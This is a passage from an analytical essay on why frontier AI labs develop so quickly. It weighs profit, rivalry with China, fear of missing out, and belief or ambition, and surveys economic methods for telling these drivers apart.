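Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want AGI. Researchers disagree about the Chinese government's intentions. ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence it is racing to superintelligence. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that China is pursuing AGI seriously, partly through approaches other than the large language models American labs favour.

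The American argument doesn't require China to be racing now. China could change its policy if it saw an opportunity, and its companies might reach AGI without a government plan. But the argument does depend on how Chinese labs make progress. A Chinese lab that is nine months behind could overtake American labs that stopped for a year if it works independently. If it mostly copies what they release, it would catch up after nine months but then have nothing left to copy.

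### Did a narrower gap make the labs faster?

If competition with China drives the labs, they should speed up when Chinese models get closer. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a popular ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers.

Epoch AI's capabilities index began climbing faster during this period. But many Americans took Chinese labs seriously only after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and neither the index nor chip sales clearly accelerated further after that.

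This is some evidence, though not very strong, that China is not a major cause of the labs' speed. The labs may already have been going as fast as their chips allowed, and new data centres take years to build. Other causes of speed can also hide any effect China has. According to WPXI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

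### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, Trump refused to slow AI development, but he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on its risks and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier. Chip export controls were not part of those discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

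The two governments set the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by an account linked to Chinese state television, listed the likely topics as a shared way to grade risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. None of these topics would limit how fast either country develops AI.

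Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Bessent insisted the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

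Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

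### Would the labs slow down if China did?

China would first have to slow down in a way that others could check. Inspectors could monitor power use at the largest data centres and count the chips in each training run, although a company might hide some training by spreading it over many small sites. A channel for reporting incidents isn't enough, because a lab can train models at full speed without having an accident to report.

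American labs could say now how they would respond to Chinese limits on AI development. A lab could promise, for example, to keep its training runs below a certain size for as long as inspectors confirm that Chinese labs are doing the same. That would be more informative than saying it would welcome a pause, because outsiders could tell whether the lab had kept its promise. But a lab that sincerely wanted to match those limits might still refuse to make the promise, for fear of its American rivals.

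A better test would be whether a lab supports a US law that limits every American lab and takes effect only once inspectors confirm that China has slowed down. A lab worried only about rivals, American or Chinese, should support it. A lab that opposed it would either distrust the inspections or have another reason to hurry, such as profit or a wish to see AGI sooner.

Changes in the American lead offer a weaker test that doesn't depend on a treaty. If rivalry with China drives the speed, American labs should slow down when their lead over Chinese models grows from six to 12 months, even if their American rivals are as close as before.

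## Do beliefs, curiosity and ambition drive AI development independently of money?

A lab leader might hurry even with no rival close behind and little profit to gain, because of what she believes about AI or wants from it. But beliefs can also affect development through the profit motive. An investor who thinks AGI is five years away expects larger profits than one who thinks it is fifty years away, so she pays for more chips. Belief drives development independently of money only if people would give up money to go faster, or would go just as fast for less money.

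### An ideology of scale

The journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She says they take other people's data and creative work, underpay the people who label their data, and employ so many of the top researchers that they control what the public learns about AI. She also says they describe themselves as a good empire that must beat an evil one. Hao told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI first described Google as the evil empire, and that Silicon Valley now mostly describes China that way. On this account, the companies develop AI faster because they believe the good empire has to get there first.

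Hao also thinks the companies value size for its own sake. She said in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom* that they "pray at the altar of scale" and expand their models in ways that make no business sense. Unlike a company that cared only about returns, one that believed in scale would keep buying chips even after another chip cost more than it earned.

This argument was stronger when the companies had less revenue. Hao said they had no business model that would return a profit, but Anthropic has since made an operating profit in one quarter, and Amazon's cloud earns a healthy margin. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she also argues that the huge data centres aren't technically necessary, because DeepSeek trained a competitive model for about $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not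 the earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Much of the new capacity also serves customers, and that takes computing power no matter how little the model cost to train.

Hao's explanation fits the most ambitious plans better. She points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, at an estimated cost of $10 trillion. Under the assumptions used earlier for the hyperscalers, equipment and buildings worth that much would have to bring in about $2.1 trillion a year after running costs to earn a 10% return. It's hard to see how anyone could expect that without believing in something close to AGI. But Altman has only announced the target, which is weaker evidence of belief than spending the $10 trillion would be.

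In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao describes both colonialism and the AI industry as fusions of capitalism and ideology. She doesn't claim that ideology works separately from money.

### Why wait for people who don't understand?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that a small elite's vision often determines what a technology is used for. They call the tech industry's vision the "AI illusion", the belief that people of genius are working for the common good and should therefore make the important decisions. *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, an excerpt adapted from the book, argues that this vision has been as important as profit in pushing the industry in an antidemocratic direction.

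Acemoglu and Johnson are writing about the direction of technology rather than its speed, but the vision they describe could affect speed too. A company whose leaders think the public's fears come from ignorance has little reason to wait until people agree. They quote a venture capitalist who suggested that people may stop fearing a technology only once it is fully part of their daily lives. If he is right, the best answer to objections is to release products sooner. They also say that Google collected data for Books and Maps without asking permission and hoped that things would sort themselves out. This saved Google money as well as time, so we can't use the example to separate the vision from the profit motive.

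A vision can also distort how people read evidence. One of the book's main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter of the Suez Canal, who then tried to build a canal at sea level through Panama. According to Principus, a website that summarises the book, his company needed at least four or five times as much capital as it first raised, and many builders died of disease. He didn't switch to a design with locks until 1887, and he never finished the canal. Lesseps presumably wanted the canal to make money, so his vision didn't replace the profit motive, but it led him to misjudge what would be profitable.

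### What futurist ideas imply about delay

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL, from the movements' initials. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, and extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people, and modern cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists think an action's value depends mostly on its effects on the far future.

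Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism. Even if that is right, an idea's origins don't show how it affects the speed of development. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they also claim that these ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone who works on AGI accepts them.

Torres and Gebru argue that AGI matters so much to believers because of how many future lives they think are at stake. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. In the believers' view, those people will exist only if AGI goes well. Gebru adds that this belief suits billionaires because it directs their money and talent toward saving humanity rather than helping the people they exploit.

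But high stakes aren't a reason to hurry. Nick Bostrom, whom Gebru and Torres treat as a central figure, argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that for someone who counts all future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that reasoning, longtermists should accept almost any delay that makes AI safer.

Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would be worth accepting for that person only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

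Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, come closest to this second view. They are the only group discussed here whose main belief is about speed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A lab leader who agreed would count every month of testing as a harm, but that follows only if the testing does little to prevent disasters. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, so he gains if people accept his argument.

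Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much speed the wish to save lives could explain. For eagerness alone to produce the modelled speed, lab leaders would have to count each month of delay as a 2.5% loss. Even if AGI would end all deaths at once, only about 0.06% of the people alive would die during a month of delay, about a fortieth of that loss. A middle-aged founder's own risk of dying before AGI arrives is about as low. If eagerness explains the speed, it must come mostly from another motive, such as the wish to be first.

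People in the seven movements also disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* notes that Gebru and Torres count both Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky as TESCREALists, although the two men agree on little. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built with today's knowledge would probably kill everyone, and he campaigns to stop it. The label therefore can't predict whether someone will try to speed up AI development or slow it down. The movements' ideas may still explain why people in these circles, including both men, think AGI is possible and important.

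### "Someone will build it anyway"

A person who fears AGI may still build it if she thinks it is inevitable and would rather someone careful built it. Anthropic has defended its work this way since its early years. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Elon Musk has reasoned that if AGI is coming anyway, he may as well try to build it first.

This belief can start a race even if nobody wants money. Suppose a founder thinks that a rival's AGI would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster and hers would have a 20% chance. If she has a one-in-four chance of finishing first and her entry changes nothing else, she lowers the overall risk from 30% to 27.5%. But if her entry makes every lab hurry and adds five percentage points to each lab's risk, the overall risk rises to 32.5%. Her entry lowers the overall risk only if the extra hurry adds less than 2.5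 points. Founders are poor judges of their own carefulness, and a founder who is no more careful than her rivals can't lower the risk at all by entering.

Gebru describes a cycle in which people alarmed by one lab start another. Each new lab made AGI look more inevitable to the next founder. Musk and others started OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and people who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to start Anthropic. In 2023, Musk signed a call for a pause, then launched his own lab, xAI, within months.

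The AI Now Institute says the people who speak most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. This is hard to prove, because other people might have started similar labs a little later. But people who had expressed serious worries about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The belief that AI is inevitable depends on there being rivals who would build it, rather than on money. Under the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a founder who distrusts other labs could end up taking the risks she started her own lab to prevent.

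### A problem too sweet to leave

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He was explaining why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. In 1949, he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly because nobody had a workable design. Two years later, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that Oppenheimer considered too technically sweet to argue against.

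Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked why he worked on something potentially dangerous. In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he kept doing his research when he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". By 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about AI, he had stopped using Oppenheimer's line.

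Hinton's career is good evidence that curiosity can sustain research without much money. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end, and someone who wanted to get rich in the 1980s would have chosen other work.

The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that progress on a problem attracts curious people to it. Physicists were no more curious in 1951 than in 1949, but the problem had become more attractive because they could see how to solve it. Something similar probably happened in AI once neural networks began to work well in the 2010s, so curiosity could explain some of the acceleration even though people were just as curious during the AI winter. But data centres still require money, and a curious researcher doesn't need to work on the largest model and might find it more interesting to work out how a small one does arithmetic.

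Status among peers is more closely tied to speed than curiosity is, because scientists give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A researcher who stops for six months risks seeing someone else publish her result. If a common rule made every lab slow down, nobody would lose status relative to their peers, but a curious researcher would still have to wait for the answer.

Legacy is a stronger version of the same motive, because people rarely remember those who almost built something. Ethics Unwrapped quotes the journalist Andrew Marantz, who observed that refraining from building something "is no way to get into the history books". A founder who wants to be remembered may race to build AI even if she would give away all the profits.

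### When profitable work feels right

People also tend to believe what suits them. In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), pairs of participants negotiated over a real lawsuit about a road accident, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Each first guessed what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Motorcyclists guessed much higher than drivers, although both had read the same documents. When participants knew their role before reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their role seems to have affected how people read the evidence, not just what they said to get a better deal.

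Someone who joins a frontier lab and then reads about the dangers of AI is like a participant who already knows her role. She may sincerely conclude that the risk is small, or that her lab is the one to manage it. Her sincerity is poor evidence that the belief is independent of money, because money may have shaped it. Beliefs that people held before they had a financial stake are better evidence.

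Some people can work on AI without deceiving themselves about its dangers. Ethics Unwrapped describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. Asked how he could keep helping to build it, he said that in the meantime he got to have a nice house and car. Self-serving bias would have lowered his estimate, so he seems to have taken the money while still believing the risk was high.

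### What researchers give up

A good measure of a motive is how much money people will give up for it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had received several job offers. He compared the offers each person had received, rather than different people's pay, because the best scientists can get both high salaries and freedom to do research. Employers that let scientists publish their research offered salaries roughly a quarter lower.

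Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach (2014) later surveyed more than 1,900 American doctoral students in science and engineering and found more variety. Most preferred a job that let them publish, but they differed widely in how much salary they would give up for it. Some scientists clearly will accept lower salaries to do the work they like, but neither study covers frontier labs, which keep much of their research private and pay extremely well. Hao says in Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past* that packages of over a million dollars drew top researchers out of universities. Those who moved generally gave up some freedom to publish and gained money, the opposite of the trade that Stern measured.

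Some AI leaders seem to be motivated by more than money. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, said in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, though it still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. But he invests in many other companies across the AI industry, as Rana el Kaliouby pointed out when interviewing Hao for Masters of Scale.

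Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover their predictions rather than their reasons for doing the work. In the closest evidence on motives, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were divided, with about 38% choosing faster progress, 35% slower progress, and the rest the current speed. More than a third of them also gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

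*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied motives directly, though not in AI. Among more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates at American companies, those who cared more about intellectual challenge produced more innovations, and so did those who cared more about money. Evidently, both motives can drive the same researcher.

Some people have given up money because they thought AI was moving too fast or too carelessly. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity. Ethics Unwrapped cites a former researcher's count that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Jan Leike, one of those who left, said that safety had "taken a backseat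 to shiny products".

These departures show that belief in slowing down can outweigh money, but they may also have made the labs faster. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers want it to be more cautious. If half of those 30 resign, the cautious share falls from 30% to 18% (15 of 85). Other cautious people may never join. Hao says several of her friends who are AI researchers stayed out of the industry partly because they disagreed with the pursuit of AGI. The people inside a lab can therefore be much keener on speed than the field as a whole, even if nobody has changed their mind.

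In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. They may have believed in him or in the mission, but money may also have motivated them, because the company was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion and the sale was at risk without him.

### Old beliefs, new money

Belief alone doesn't explain the speed of AI development, which should otherwise have taken off much earlier. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Transhumanists were organising by the early 1990s, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI with a book in 2007. But chip sales surged only in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that many people wanted to use the technology. Accelerationism can't have started the boom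 either, since its adherents began using the name only in 2022.

One possible reply is that belief used to be rare and has since spread. Gebru says that a little over a decade ago, many people in the field laughed at Musk's warnings about AI. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2023, but they did so after seeing what the new models could do, so their belief followed the progress.

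Belief led a few people to start developing AI before there were any profits, and money then determined how large the work became. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, when few investors were interested. Musk and Peter Thiel, whom Gebru and Torres count among the believers, helped fund them. Anthropic's early money came largely from people connected with effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, put in about $500 million in 2022.

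That was a lot for a company with almost no revenue, but it is less than 0.4% of the $141 billion Anthropic has now raised. Jaiswal reports that billionaires who hold TESCREAL views have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the cause. Even $50 billion would be only about 7% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

A small early push can still matter years later. Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year once the boom begins, and believers made it begin two years sooner. Computing power today would then be 6.25 times what it would have been without them, but it would be growing at the same rate. Belief would explain why AI is so far along, but not why it keeps growing so fast.

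Nobody knows by how many years people who believed in AGI sped up AI development, or whether they sped it up at all. The Google researchers who designed the transformer were working on translation, not AGI, and Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT came out. But Google was slow to release them, and might have stayed slow if OpenAI hadn't existed.

Acemoglu and Johnson describe a similar sequence in medicine. In the late 1980s, there was very little research on HIV treatments. Activists changed how the public saw people with the disease, political pressure and money followed, and by the late 1990s there were drugs that slowed the disease. The activists' convictions came first, but developing the treatments took millions of dollars.

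### Conviction or sales pitch?

Much of the evidence for ideology comes from statements executives made while asking for something. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, argues that AGI helps AI companies attract investment, sell to businesses and recruit staff. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many researchers regard the companies' claims about AGI as marketing. Hao told The Intercept that Altman's description of AGI changes with his audience, from a wonderful digital assistant for consumers to a cure for cancer when he addresses Congress. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system that could bring in $100 billion.

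A speech about AGI is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose a founder has an even chance of being a true believer. If 95% of believers and 80% of non-believers who needed the money would talk about AGI to investors, hearing the talk raises the chance only to 54%. Now suppose that 30% of believers would turn down a fortune to keep working on AGI, but only 3% of non-believers would. Seeing a founder do that raises the chance to 91%. Critics who quote manifestos and interviews are mostly relying on the weaker kind of evidence, as are executives who cite their own ideals.

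Hao told Scientific American that it is really hard to tell whether Altman is a believer or has just found other people's beliefs politically useful. She also says that he made OpenAI a nonprofit with an inspiring mission because it couldn't match Google's money and needed another way to recruit. That would be a cynical use of belief, but it could work only if researchers believed in the mission enough to turn down better offers. In that case, their belief helped OpenAI get started whether or not Altman shared it.

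## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Profit, rivalry, fear of missing out and belief in AGI all predict that AI companies will spend heavily and hurry, so more examples of heavy spending can't show which of them matters most. Researchers need cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. Such cases are rare, and even then a company may do what one explanation predicts for a different reason.

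### When companies move together

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began to spend much more on AI equipment in 2023, and interprets this as the start of an infrastructure race. But ChatGPT had just come out, and all four companies could see how many people wanted to use it. They might all have raised their spending at that time even if each had ignored the others.

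The economist Charles Manski used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a group influences its members. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors and saw a person and a reflection move together couldn't tell which was causing the other to move. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993), he showed that a researcher can't detect a group's influence without first knowing who belongs to it. Even then, whether the researcher can detect it depends on how the things that define the group relate to the things that directly affect behaviour. This is a problem for anyone studying AI companies, because selling AI and computing power makes them rivals and also exposes them to the same news.

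When two companies raise their spending after the same good news, an outsider can't tell from the increases alone whether the companies are also reacting to each other. Suppose each raises its spending by $10 billion. They may have ignored each other and decided that the news justified the full amount. Or the news may have justified only $5 billion, and each company added half of whatever its rival added (5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10).

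Telling these cases apart requires an outside cause that changes one company's spending without directly affecting the other's. Economists call this an instrument. Suppose a local tax break initially leads the first company to spend $4 billion more. If the companies ignore each other, the second company's spending doesn't change. If each adds half of what the other adds, the second ends up spending about $2.7 billion more and the first about $5.3 billion more.

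### What people say, and to whom

Companies' own accounts of why they hurry may be unreliable, because they have reasons to shape the answer. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares what Chinese firms say about AI with what they then invest in it. When a firm talks about AI more than usual, its later investment doesn't measurably rise. Among firms that have trouble raising money, more talk is associated with slightly less investment three quarters later.

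Rivalry could distort these statements in either direction. *Caught up in the AI rat race* examines whether competitive pressure leads firms to overstate their AI investment, known as AI washing, or to understate it so that rivals learn less. Overstating seems to work, at least for a while. Ju's 2026 dissertation, *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, found that firms that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital without producing better results. These studies compare what firms say with what they spend, which accountants can check, but motives can't be audited in the same way.

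Researchers could compare what the same people say in public and in private, using board minutes, internal messages and emails disclosed in lawsuits. If a chief executive tells the public that his lab must hurry to cure diseases, but tells his board that it must hurry to sign big customers before a rival does, the second reason is probably closer to the truth.

But people write private messages for an audience too. A research manager who wants more chips will stress the threat from a rival because that gets budgets approved. Lawyers also choose which emails to show a court. The most useful documents are ones people wrote before a decision, especially if they said what would change their minds.

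### How much of the speed is due to profit?

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's motives wouldn't always yield a percentage for each cause. Suppose AI development has these speeds, in made-up units, with and without money and belief in AGI:

| | Without belief | With belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without money | 1 | 1.5 |
| With money | 2 | 6 |

Money and belief together raise the speed by 5. If we add money first, it raises the speed by 1, and belief adds the other 4. If we add belief first, it raises the speed by 0.5, and money adds the other 4.5. Money's share of the increase is therefore 20% or 90%, depending on the order. Similarly, in Gan's model, the contest's share of the risk depended on what he removed first.

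Averaging the two orders gives 2.75 for money and 2.25 for belief, or 55% and 45%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 as a fair way for partners to divide what they earn together. One advantage is that the shares add up to the total. But 3.5 of the 5 units appear only when money and belief are both present, and the average gives each of them half. That split may be fair, but it comes from the averaging method rather than from evidence about AI.

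Knowing which cause came first doesn't tell us how to divide the credit either. Believers started some of the labs before there was much money in AI, but crediting belief with 0.5 and money with the other 4.5 would ignore the fact that money would have added only 1 without believers to spend it.

The share of the speed due to profit therefore has no single value, but we can calculate how much the speed would fall if the money disappeared and people kept their beliefs. It would fall from 6 to 1.5, a drop of 75%. A policymaker deciding whether to tax data centres needs that kind of number and doesn't need to know how much each cause contributed.

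### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what a company would do if only one driver influenced it. "Belief or ambition" covers cultural and psychological drivers. In every row, some predictions are the same, and the last column lists them.

| Situation | Profit motive | Competitive pressure | Fear of missing out | Belief or ambition | Predictions that coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
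| Investors punish spending | Cuts, unless it trusts its own forecast more | Cuts little if rivals keep spending | Keeps spending if others do | Keeps spending while it has cash and control | All but profit |
| A rival releases a better model | No change, unless it learns something about demand or technology | Speeds up if it can still catch up | Speeds up even if it can't | Speeds up if it wants to be first; curiosity changes little | All but profit, mostly |
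| It has no close rival | Keeps its pace | Slows down | Slows down | Keeps its pace, unless it mainly wanted to beat someone | Profit with belief; pressure with fear |
| A common rule binds every firm | Slows down, but opposed the rule | Slows down, and wanted the rule | Slows down, and is relieved | Slows down; opposed the rule if eager, wanted it if worried | All slow down |
| A profitable product doesn't need a frontier model | Makes do with a cheaper model | Does the same, unless a rival's better model would take its customers | Trains a frontier model because others do | Trains a frontier model anyway | Profit with pressure, often; fear with belief |
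| Its own evidence turns bad while others keep spending | Cuts | Cuts once building costs more than falling behind | Keeps spending | Keeps spending and expects AGI to prove it right | Fear with belief |

The row about a common rule is the least useful if we look only at speed, because a rule that works slows every company down, whatever its motive. We can learn more from what companies lobbied for before the rule and whether they push up against its limit afterwards.

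Competitive pressure and fear of missing out are hard to tell apart until a company's own evidence turns bad. In the earlier data centre example, a firm that lowers its estimate of the chance that a market will exist from 60% to 30% and still builds may be responding sensibly to its rivals. If it lowers its estimate to 10%, competition no longer justifies building. A firm that builds anyway could be acting on fear of missing out or on a belief in AGI. To tell which, we would need to see what it did when its rivals stopped spending, because we would expect it to continue if it believed in AGI but not if it was afraid of missing out.

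These tests are also hard to interpret in practice. A firm that keeps spending after its own bad result may reasonably trust its rivals' evidence more. Investors don't consistently punish spending, either. On one day in April 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all announced higher spending. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's shares then fell more than 6% in late trading, Microsoft's barely moved and Alphabet's rose almost 7%.

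Investors can also punish a company for being too slow. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% for the year because of worries that it was falling behind. A company that spends more after such a fall could be doing what its shareholders want. October's sell-off is also a poor test, since Alphabet's disappointing search revenue helped cause it.

### Peer effects in other industries

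Economists have studied how companies influence one another's decisions, and some of their methods would suit the study of AI. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, Leary and Roberts (2014) isolated the part of each company's share-price movement that reflected events specific to it, then checked whether its competitors changed how they financed themselves. Their data covered 9,126 companies from 1965 to 2008.

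Companies followed their competitors in taking on debt. A typical rise (one standard deviation) in competitors' debt, relative to their size, led a company to raise its own by about 10%. Because each company's response prompts further responses, the effect of an outside change grew by 8% in industries with many firms and by more than 70% in industries with few. Smaller and less profitable companies followed the leaders, but not the other way around.

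Those results are about borrowing, but the same share-price shocks had little effect on competitors' investment or research spending, the decisions that matter most for AI.

Bustamante and Frésard (2021), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, did find an effect on investment, using a different instrument. They give the example of two competing furniture makers, one in Austin and one in Boston. The Boston company tends to invest more when unrelated companies nearby, such as makers of optical equipment, invest more, because neighbours share knowledge about business conditions. The Austin company presumably doesn't follow Boston's optical industry. So if it also tends to invest more when Boston's optical companies do, it is probably responding to its competitor.

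In a 2017 draft that covered more than 6,000 companies, Bustamante and Frésard estimated that a company invests about 10% more when its competitors' investment rises by one standard deviation. They also replaced each competitor with a random company from the same city that made something else, repeated this 1,000 times, and found no effect. This suggests that the original result doesn't just reflect a general boom.

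The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. A shock that concerns only one company gives its competitors no reason to change their view of the market. Bustamante and Frésard deliberately used changes that did carry information about the market, and concluded that companies learn from one another's investment. They also found evidence against the idea that managers copy to protect their reputations. If they are right, a lot of copying in ordinary industries is a reasonable way to use other people's knowledge, rather than a result of fear of missing out or pressure from rivals.

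It is unclear how well this applies to the hyperscalers. The response was stronger in industries that a few firms dominate, and cloud computing is one of them. But it was also stronger among smaller companies with poorer information, whereas the hyperscalers are enormous and can see their own customers' orders.

A harder test is whether companies follow a signal that carries no information. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2016), in *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment*, found that companies cut their own investment when competitors' share prices fell for reasons unrelated to the competitors' prospects. Dessaint and colleagues think managers couldn't fully distinguish the false signals from real news, so the cuts look like an honest mistake rather than a result of fear.

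A similar test for AI would need a rise in one company's spending that had nothing to do with AI's prospects. For example, a company might rush to finish a data centre before a tax break expired. If its rivals sped up too, even though they knew why it was rushing and lost no customers because of it, that would be good evidence of fear of missing out.

Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw (2018) report in *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* that companies typically invest more when the average competitor's share price is higher, but less when the higher price belongs to a competitor that is a particular threat or leads the industry. The second pattern fits the racing models in which a firm gives up after falling too far behind. So a lab that slows down after a rival's breakthrough may still be responding to competition.

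### Timing responses to a rival's release

An event study compares what happened around a dated event with what would normally have happened. For AI, the obvious events are releases of strong models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It compares companies whose shares usually move a lot with AI news to companies whose shares don't. The first group's shares returned about 1.1 percentage points more over the three trading days around a release, but only about 0.3 points more around 36 releases from less prominent developers.

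This shows that investors treat a new frontier model as good news for companies exposed to AI, but not that any rival sped up. To show that, researchers would have to replace share prices with data on rivals' own decisions, such as when they start training a model, how long they test it, when they release it and how many chips they order.

Spending is the easiest of these to observe, but companies report it only once a quarter and often commit to it years ahead. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, a period that covers only about ten quarterly reports from each company. Even in daily data, the effects of releases that are close together can overlap. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) handles this by estimating those effects jointly, but that won't work well when one quarterly report covers both releases.

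The event can also be hard to date. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had begun to use and analyse it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, a later Chinese model to which markets reacted at once. Rivals may also know about a model long before the public. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* distinguishes the capabilities a lab has deployed from those it has only internally. If a rival's staff hear in March about a model that comes out in June, they may speed up in April, and an event study of the release would wrongly count their response as part of the normal pace before it.

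Researchers could partly get around this by comparing close rivals with distant ones. If a better coding model comes out, labs that sell coding tools should speed up more than labs that don't, whatever else is happening in the industry. Apple is another possible comparison, since it didn't join the rush to build data centres. But Apple makes most of its money from devices, so the difference may have little to do with how it responds to rivals.

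### Comparing founders with hired managers

If belief or ambition drives the spending, founder-controlled companies should spend more than others when investors object. Among the big four, that means comparing Meta and Alphabet, which their founders control, with Amazon and Microsoft.

The comparison can't show much with only four companies. There are six ways to pick two out of four, so even if founder control made no difference, the two founder-controlled companies would be the top two spenders by chance about one time in six. In fact, Amazon planned to spend the most in 2026.

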